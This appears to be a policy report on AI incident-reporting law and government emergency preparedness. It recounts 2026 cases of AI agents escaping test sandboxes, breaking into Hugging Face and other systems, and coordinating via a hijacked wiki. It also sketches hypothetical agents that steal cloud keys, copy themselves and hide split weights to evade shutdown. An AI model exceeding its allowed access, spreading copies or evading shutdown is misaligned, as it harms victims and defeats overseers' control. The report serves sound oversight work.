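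A longer list of reportable events would not help much if the reports still contained so little detail. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI could have described the July breach in a paragraph without mentioning that staff had seen warnings in May and June. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the instructions put on the model, whether anything similar had happened before, and what the company will change before it restarts.

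Even if the breach had counted, none of the deadlines would have required an earlier report. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public on 21 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

Hugging Face may have had a clearer duty to report than OpenAI did. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that under UK and EU data-protection law, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. A company whose agent breaks in may therefore have no duty to report under an AI law, while the company it broke into must notify a regulator within 72 hours if the breach puts people's data at risk.

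### Whether the EU rule covers unreleased models

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, which matters because another company might choose not to.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly include a break-in that kills nobody and disrupts no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code sets a deadline for reporting them, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

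A second doubt is whether the Act covers the models most likely to escape from a test. Küsters sets out the argument in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The Act regulates products. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. Developers run their most dangerous tests before release. If an unreleased model escapes from one of those tests and attacks a hospital, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply.

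One good reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), and a model inside another company's servers has certainly reached the real world, whatever its developer intended. But nobody knows whether a court would treat an accidental escape as a real-world test. Andrš (2026) offers another reply in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. The Commission also told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

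Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The breach involved both an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. If the duty to report depends on whether a model is on the market, the results could be arbitrary, because a company might have to report an attack involving one of its products but not the same attack carried out by a more capable research model alone.

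The Commission's interpretation fits the purpose of the law better, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute it in court for years. Küsters recommends that the Commission settle the matter through the code or new guidance. That would be quicker than amending the Act, although guidance would not bind a court either.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much discretion companies have in the meantime. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit.

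News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report on the German wiki where its agents exchanged messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed a filing but would not give its date. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not file one. Both had covered the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant. These filings are confidential, so the public can't check which account is correct.

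The AI Office has since done more than receive reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta add that the office had judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

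### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. Its brief recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. The table pairs each change with an event from 2026 that shows why the change might matter.

| Recommendation | An event it bears on |
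|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June, before the agents had entered Hugging Face |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The research model behind most of the attack was never for sale |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | OpenAI agreed with its reviewers that they would not cover its safeguards |
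| Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something | Researchers could not tell who had run some of the agents they found |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Almost all the evidence the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later |
| Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government about a breach |
| Require repair plans, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI repaired its software library in July, and agents soon found new routes |

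Reporting near-misses matters most, because it can bring in an outsider while there is still time to prevent harm. If the law had required OpenAI to report the warnings its staff received on 27 June and 5 July, an outsider might have become involved before the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Warning | Report due after 72 hours | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
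| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

Both reports would have arrived before the breach under a deadline of 72 hours or five days, but could have arrived after it began under California's 15-day deadline. An early report would have helped only if someone had then asked why the test was still running. An official might have asked after reading the report, or a manager at OpenAI might have asked because the company had to write it.

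Near-misses are also more common than disasters, so they reveal trends sooner. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They cite hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury, and an estimate of 300 near-misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a regulator that hears of one harmful event a year could also collect about 300 near-miss reports. Chance alone would move that total up or down by about 17, so a 20% increase, or 60 extra reports, would be obvious within a year, while the same increase in harmful events could go unnoticed for centuries.

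Nobody has measured this ratio for AI agents, and it may be very different. Companies would disagree about what counts as a near-miss. An agent that tries once to access a restricted system has arguably created one, and a large developer might record thousands of such attempts a day. The federal definition of a near-miss is a reasonable start. A regulator could ask for individual reports of the worst cases and monthly totals for the rest.

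The EU's code already includes part of this arrangement. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that the code requires companies to consider near-misses when they identify risks and update their safety documents, although the reporting duty covers only serious incidents. A company that tracks near-misses for its own use could send a summary to the AI Office with little extra work.

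The rules on preserving data need a minimum period. In two of the year's cases, Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false police tip and up to five months to notice a visa application. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had none left to investigate in either case, while a one-year minimum would easily have covered both. The rules should cover the agent's commands and written reasoning, the instructions it received, the version of the model and the network traffic, because an investigator who lacks one of these may not be able to tell whether the agent was instructed to act as it did.

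Identifying an agent's operator is hard. A developer could have its agents attach a signed label to every request they send, so that a website owner who finds strange traffic can look up whom to contact. But an agent that has escaped may send requests by a route that doesn't add the label. The label would therefore help less with agents that hide than with careless ones, and a developer would still have to search its own logs when somebody reports an attack.

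As an example of independent investigation, Küsters points to aviation, where investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, so investigators can criticise the regulator too. The law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Victims can still use the underlying facts. The board can't order repairs, but the transport department must answer its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

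An equivalent body for AI would need the right to enter a company, copy its records and interview its staff without the company choosing the questions. The outside reviewers at OpenAI did not examine why people let the agents continue, but an investigator with legal powers could have put that question to the staff who answered the June alert.

The last recommendation, on sharing lessons, also has a precedent in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. A developer that discovers its agents can escape through a widely used piece of software is in much the same position as United, because other developers using that software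 may face the same risk.

### Federal demands in October and November 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, according to Fischer and Presta. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI that President Trump formed in late September, has tried to fill this gap by other means.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and similar events. The voluntary federal guidance, published the next day, separately invites companies to tell the three agencies that wrote it about incidents and near-misses.

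"Immediately" is stricter than any state or EU deadline, but the task force left unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand. The guidance is mainly about agents that act without instructions, while the demand also covers outsiders who get past a model's safeguards.

The approach changed in mid-November, when the task force recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents voluntarily. This account comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news page that cites an administration official. According to Emergent, officials thought that existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. They also discussed Michael's unfinished work on standard reporting procedures.

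The task force advised agencies to limit liability but did not set the limits, and each agency will move at its own pace. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which had signalled possible legal action against AI companies over safety, attended the meeting. A company's lawyers would want the commission to promise limits on liability in writing before they sent it a frank account of a failure.

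Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. RadarFirst's *FRONTIER Act AI incident management* describes a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require reports of serious incidents. Federal standards could also displace the state ones without a new statute. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that New York's regulator will be able to accept federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting. Companies would then not have to report the same incident several times, but the change would not be worthwhile if the federal standards were weaker.

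### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that the report could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew. The company's lawyers will therefore want to keep it short, even though its safety staff will want to write it in full.

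Suppose an agent has broken into another firm, and its operator expects to pay $50 million in damages, fines and legal costs if this becomes known. If the operator reports the break-in, it pays the $50 million. If it stays silent, it pays only if somebody else finds out, but then it also pays the penalty for not reporting. For a company that cares only about money, reporting is cheaper when:

*chance of discovery > cost after reporting / (cost if discovered + penalty for silence)*

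| Rule | Penalty for silence | Cost after reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | $50 million | 98% |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $50 million | 94% |
| The EU's maximum, for a company with $30 billion in turnover | $900 million | $50 million | 5% |
| California's, plus a safe harbour that removes $30 million of the cost | $1 million | $20 million | 39% |

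The state penalties are too small to make much difference to a large developer. The EU's could matter a great deal, provided the duty to report applies. The lawyers' argument about unreleased models suggests that it doesn't, in which case there is no penalty for failing to report.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and some of their staff would refuse to hide a break-in. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting. But delays have been common even at companies that eventually disclose. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that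 a Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

A safe harbour encourages companies to report incidents by promising a smaller penalty, or none, to those that report promptly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argued for one in 2024, along with penalties for misreporting and funding for the agency that receives the reports. The EU's code offers much weaker protection. Its signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", which Hennis thinks makes it easier to report doubtful cases. This wording doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report against the company.

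Aviation has the longest experience with safe harbours. After the crash near Dulles, the FAA set up a reporting programme for pilots and others, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over them, has collected the reports instead since 1976 and removes the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

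In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did from punishment. The country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The figures can't show whether the duty or the protection mattered more, because Denmark introduced them together. They also don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented. But they leave little doubt that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

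Aviation also supplies the best evidence against voluntary disclosure programmes, which can make a regulator reluctant to enforce the rules against a company whose cooperation it depends on. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of aircraft. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline could avoid a fine if it had stopped the violation. Southwest kept flying the uninspected planes for several more days, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only the following year, when two of its inspectors were about to testify to Congress.

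The aviation evidence also applies imperfectly to AI. The NASA system and the Danish law mainly protect individuals who made honest mistakes and gained nothing from them. An AI developer may have saved money or time by running a risky test without proper monitoring. If reporting an incident removed the consequences for the developer, it could take the same risk again and rely on another report to protect it. The harm would fall on people who never agreed to that risk.

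These objections are stronger against a broad safe harbour than a narrow one. A sensible version would cover near-misses and incidents that stayed inside the company, if the company reported them within a few days and kept its records. It would not cover deliberate or repeated violations, or take away an injured company's right to compensation. Under those terms, OpenAI could have reported the June alert without fear of a fine, but it would have had no protection for the July attack if it had let the test continue.

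The federal recommendation seems to cover a broader range of incidents, including some critical ones that have already hurt outsiders, but it limits only regulatory liability. Federal agencies can't waive a victim's lawsuit or a state's penalties. If federal fines made up $10 million of the $50 million in the example, waiving them would lower the figure in the first row of the table from 98% to 78%, which would persuade a company to report only if it already expected to be found out.

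Who receives the reports may matter as much as the promise. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant to serve both learning and accountability. NIST sets standards but doesn't punish anyone, so it could take voluntary reports, roughly as NASA does for pilots, while another agency received the mandatory reports and enforced the law. The two channels need a clear boundary, or companies will send everything to the one without penalties.

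Employees can also provide information, independently of the company's calculation. California's law forbids developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of that law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection for reporting dangers uses the same high threshold as the incident rules, so an engineer worried about a near-miss can't be sure it applies.

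### What a regulator can do with a report

A report prevents harm only if the agency that receives it has people who understand it and the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society will bear most of the burden of reporting without much of the benefit. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials' sharing of developers' assessments of internal use, since these assessments may contain the earliest signs of a danger to national security.

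Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), the state's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The act doesn't let the office order a developer to stop a test or withdraw a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's TFAIA portal. This could help the owner of a website that an agent has attacked, but the office would then have to work out whose agent it was.

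Large developers in New York will help pay for the regulator's work on the disclosure statements they have to file, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The new office can also make rules, which might let it ask for better reports than the four facts the statute requires. Private parties have no right to sue under the act, IRMI notes, so only the state can enforce it.

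The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can say it has shut down the model and is now using a different one. A recall would then achieve very little, whereas a requirement to cut internet access during tests would also apply to the next model. An open letter described by Uuk says that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

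An agency doesn't need a large staff if it sorts its reports well. Suppose it receives 300 near-miss reports a month. If a specialist spends a full day on each, the agency needs 15 specialists. If someone sorts each report in 15 minutes and a specialist spends a day on each of the most worrying tenth, two people can do the work. But they have to be able to tell which reports are the most worrying, and people with that skill can earn far more at the companies they would be supervising. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out its law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

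An agency could start by asking the same few questions about every report: whether the danger is continuing, who else might have the same weakness, whom to warn, and when the company will prove that its repair works. It could then publish how long it took to get the answers. California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because state officials put the Hugging Face breach below the threshold, that report may contain less information about the events of 2026 than the newspapers do.

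## Preparing governments for an AI emergency

Suppose a developer calls its government at two in the morning. One of its agents has left a test environment, stolen the keys to some cloud accounts, and started copies of itself at three hosting companies, one of them abroad. The developer has stopped everything on its own machines, but it has no control over the copies elsewhere and doesn't know whether there are ten or a thousand.

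The official on duty has to decide whether this is an emergency, find someone who can make the hosts act, and reach a counterpart in the other country. If the official has to work all this out during the call, the agent will probably finish before the official does.

### The gaps RAND found in 2025

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, identifies problems with detecting, escalating and containing such incidents.

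Governments and developers have no common framework for analysing a loss of control. They don't agree on which abilities could lead to one or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. The official in the example knows about the agent only because the developer noticed it and chose to call. If the agent had been running on an open model modified by a stranger, perhaps nobody would have called.

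Companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk, and there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The official therefore loses time at two in the morning arguing about whether ten copies are enough to trigger one.

Nuclear regulators long ago defined what counts as an emergency. US nuclear plants have four classes of emergency, each tied to readings and events that staff can check in the control room. Once the operator declares an emergency, it has 15 minutes to tell state and local authorities. A similar threshold for AI could depend on whether copies of a model are running on machines the developer doesn't control, whether their number is growing, and whether they can reach a system whose failure could kill people. An official could get rough answers to these questions by telephone.

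Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is a strong argument for a threshold based on what the agent can reach, because a threshold based on damage would give it more time to acquire those resources.

They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, tracking of computing resources, regular training exercises, and fast, flexible containment measures. Governments have made progress on reporting since July 2025, but the federal guidance of October 2026 still leaves severity scoring for later.

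### China's emergency plan and a proposal to extend it

China has gone further than most countries in putting AI into its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

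In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue that catastrophe prevention is underdeveloped in these documents. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make every frontier developer maintain a safety policy with capability thresholds, like the policies Anthropic and OpenAI publish. They fit their measures into the four phases that Chinese emergency law already uses.

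| Phase | What developers and officials would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Tie safeguards to capability thresholds; share information about threats; open a dedicated channel between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests; have computing providers look for AI systems that are copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault; suspend public and internal access; report to regulators or the public |
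| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without seeking to blame individuals; update the safety policy; rehearse past incidents and near-misses |

Most of the new work falls in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. If the two o'clock call came anyway, the most useful parts of their plan would be the dedicated channel and the computing providers, who could cut off the hardware the copies need.

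The proposal's main attraction is that China would not need new institutions. Its emergency system already assigns responsibilities and has handled natural disasters and epidemics. However, China's existing AI rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary commitments. Three Chinese companies signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none of them has done so. Worldwide, eight of the 20 signatories failed to publish one. Zhang and colleagues cite this record and Anthropic's weakening of its own policy as reasons to make the duty binding.

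Zhang and colleagues expect a catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which matches the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters. Those thresholds work for an earthquake because most of the destruction is over by the time officials start counting. An agent that is still copying itself may not have killed anyone yet, so its severity level should also depend on how fast it is spreading.

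China faced a mild test of its readiness in early 2026, when its technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency team also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. The episode suggests that Beijing can quickly restrict a product in organisations it controls, but it offers little evidence of how well officials could stop an agent running on private machines.

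### Circuit-breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a framework for responding after an AI system escapes control. It covers only extreme cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Planning a response makes sense only where control can be regained, so the rest of the framework depends on why people lost control.

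In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is working against people. For example, thousands of trading agents might react to each other so fast that they drain a market before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other stops the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to people's attempts to restore it.

Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers for handling accidents. They are automatic, set in advance and easy to reset. US stock exchanges already use them. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified. A circuit-breaker for AI should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

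Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an adversary with a ladder of increasingly severe steps, an idea from nuclear strategy. Higher steps need approval from more senior people, and each step stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The framework has three classes of measures.

| Class | For accidents | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing beyond a single data centre | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the agent |
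| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production |

The official with the escaped agent would have trouble using this table. Copies of the agent are at three hosting companies, which is more than class 0 allows, but cancelling some stolen accounts is far milder than splitting a national network. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and expects few incidents to involve only two or three data centres.

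It is also unclear whether the agent is an adversary. It may be trying to survive, or it may have started the copies to finish its test faster. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to later work, including how to tell the two kinds of incident apart. Until someone solves that problem, the official should disconnect the copies immediately, as in an accident, and refuse to reconnect anything until investigators have checked it, as with an adversary. This wastes some time if the event was an accident, but wrongly assuming an accident and resetting the system could let the agent resume its work.

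The framework includes a separate checking step called threat neutralisation. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on thousands of household devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the agent once the authorities relax their restrictions. The agent would run slowly, but it would have information about how the first attempt failed. A government therefore has to look for dormant copies before it lifts the restrictions, and Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis.

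Automatic measures need a low rate of false alarms, especially at the higher classes. A breaker that checks for danger once a minute and trips wrongly once in a million checks will cause a false alarm about once every two years. If each false alarm closes one data centre at a cost of $5 million, the average cost is about $2.6 million a year, which a large company could tolerate. Closing a national network at a cost of $10 billion each time would raise the average to about $5 billion a year. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for class 2, though they might be worth having at extreme thresholds in case people lose the ability to respond.

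Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the damage roughly equals the harm that containment itself would cause. This is a sensible check on overreaction, but officials would act too late if they counted only past damage. For example, if an incident has caused $10 million of damage and the total doubles every six hours, it passes the $10 billion cost of a containment measure after 60 hours. If the shutdown then takes 12 hours to organise, the damage reaches about $41 billion. By the rule for stopping under doubt, officials can justify spending the $10 billion at the start if it has more than a one-in-four chance of preventing $40 billion of damage.

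### The cost of cutting networks or power

Some governments can shut down their national networks. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated a direct cost of at least $90 million. The cost would be much higher today in a country whose shops, hospitals and banks depend on online services. Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption lasting days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. A RAND study that Gruetzemacher cites found that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult. A partial shutdown would interfere with an escaped agent, but copies of it could probably persist elsewhere.

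Cutting the power is worse. In August 2003, a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people and cost the US an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Most areas had power back within two days, but a shutdown that lasted until investigators had searched every computer could take weeks. Gruetzemacher expects that widespread shutdowns would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

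A general power cut would also black out homes long before it stopped the computers running the agent, because large data centres have their own generators, often with fuel for a day or more. Sending someone to switch off the right building would be far less disruptive, but the government would need to know which building it was.

Gruetzemacher does not present these measures as attractive. The framework reserves power shutdowns for cases where humanity is about to be disempowered, and requires verification with extremely high confidence first. It also asks governments to make society more resilient, for example by securing food supplies and fitting power systems with physical off switches that no software can override. If a shutdown would do less harm, leaders would be more willing to order one when they had to, and an AI system planning a takeover would have more reason to expect one. These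 preparations would also help in a storm or a conventional cyberattack, so the case for them doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks an AI takeover is.

### A clearinghouse modelled on banking regulation

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators checked banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks building up across many of them. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (July 2026) sees the same weakness in AI, where each developer's safety policy covers only its own models. Mehta proposes an early warning system that covers the systems developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

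The first part of the proposal is a government clearinghouse. Company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send it reports of dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches, and models whose safe behaviour has broken down. The clearinghouse would sort the reports by severity and pass each one to a standing group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would have a playbook agreed in advance, with steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would take the most severe cases to the National Security Council.

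With this system, the official at two in the morning would know whom to call. The clearinghouse could also detect patterns no single company can see. For example, it would issue a warning if the same type of jailbreak worked against two companies' models within a set period. An early report of one of the summer's break-outs might have led other companies to check their own sandboxes.

The second part sets safety requirements in advance, much as bank regulators require more capital from a bank with riskier loans. Mehta estimates how much damage a model *m* could do if it were misaligned:

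*ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)*

ECAR, or "Effective Compute-at-Risk", multiplies the computing power used in training (*C*) by the model's autonomy (*A*) and its reach into other systems (*R*). Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's current maximum. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05, scores 4 × 10^25. If the company connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes ten times as high. The company would then have to restrict the model's tools, slow its deployment or pay for more independent audits.

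Mehta adds a robustness score, which measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and a count of the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. An hour counts for more if the expert is independent and has deep access. Mehta's provisional access weights are 1.0 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. If company staff spend 1,000 hours with full access and the clearinghouse gives them an independence weight of 0.3, they earn 300 points. Fully independent outsiders who spend 1,000 hours sending questions earn 200. A developer that wants credit for outside testing would therefore have to give the testers better access.

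Requirements would normally follow recent trends in the industry's abilities, measured over weeks or a few quarters. If a model crossed a declared danger threshold, controls would tighten at once. The clearinghouse would also have to respond publicly to an index of how fast abilities were rising, but it could decide how much to tighten the rules.

The formula gives a low score to a powerful model in a sealed sandbox because the model has almost no reach, even though the seal may fail. Incidents of this kind caused most trouble in 2026, and the research model that broke into Hugging Face would probably have scored low on reach. Mehta's solution is to set a minimum reach for very capable models. It might be better to estimate what the model could reach if its sandbox failed, since the score is supposed to help people prepare for that case.

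Mehta names seven ways the whole system could fail.

| Failure | How it could happen | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by industry | Companies lobby the regulator and hire its staff | Waiting periods before officials can join a lab, disclosure of meetings, in-house experts |
| Abuse by the state | Officials use safety reports for surveillance or to punish a company | Legal limits on using the data, judicial review, an expiry date |
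| Protection of large companies | Smaller ones can't afford to comply | Duties in proportion to capability, free compliance tools |
| Gaps between countries | Developers move to places with weak rules | Shared minimum standards, export controls |
| Lost innovation | Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Rules only for frontier projects and key computing providers, cost-benefit reviews |
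| Racing and concealment | Companies hurry past a threshold before the rules tighten, or hide their progress | Gradual requirements, audits, penalties |
| Gaming the scores | Companies improve their numbers without reducing the danger | Standard scoring tables, publication of two versions of the score, outside audits |

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural problem, and banks did game their own risk estimates. For emergencies, abuse by the state deserves as much attention. A clearinghouse that holds information on every lab's most dangerous discovery would be very useful to an intelligence service, and a later government could inherit it without changing its design.

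Finance also differs from AI in that a central bank can lend money to a bank whose reserves prove too small, but there is no comparable way to recover once a misaligned system has spread. Mehta accepts this and treats the scores as estimates to test in exercises. The exercises would measure how long it takes to sort a report, how many recommended fixes companies adopt, and how long an intruder remains inside.

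The system would begin as a voluntary pilot in which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau collects reports and CAISI evaluates them. Neither can legally require anyone to report AI incidents. CAISI may also be unable to take on the work. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, found in November that CAISI, the government's small AI testing centre, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Having its staff report to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, which a clearinghouse would need to get candid reports.

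### Plans and exercises so far

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government asked NIST to help bring AI into incident response. Raunak and Cihon explain that the work includes standards, best practices and technical equipment for response teams, such as "fly-away kits" they can take to the site of an incident. NIST planned separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction.

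More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST published its report 172 days later, on 2 November. In it, NIST identifies gaps in preparedness and plans further work on monitoring and evidence. At METR's latest rate, AI abilities would have roughly tripled between the workshop and the report. That delay is normal for a standards body, and it is a good reason to issue provisional advice in the meantime, as NIST did with the October guidance.

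The White House's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

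Exercises have mostly covered familiar kinds of attack. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises in which companies and other agencies talked through security incidents involving AI systems. These led to a useful playbook for sharing information, published in January 2025, but it doesn't show how long a government would need to stop an agent running at several hosts. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to run drills for control incidents. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies are preparing for the aftermath of a major disaster. A government could join such a drill and time each step from the first call until the last copy stops.

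Governments also have to fix the weaknesses an exercise reveals. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. The government published the report only in 2020, after Covid had arrived, and much of the recommended work was unfinished. A public deadline for each fix would make similar delays less likely after an AI exercise, even if the details of the weaknesses had to stay secret.

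### Who could order a shutdown, and how fast

The official may not need an order for hosts in the same country. A hosting company can close an account that is being used with stolen keys, and most would do so at once if they believed the caller. They might reasonably hesitate, because an agent that can steal keys might also be able to imitate an official on the phone. The government and the hosts should therefore agree beforehand on a number the hosts can call back to confirm the request.

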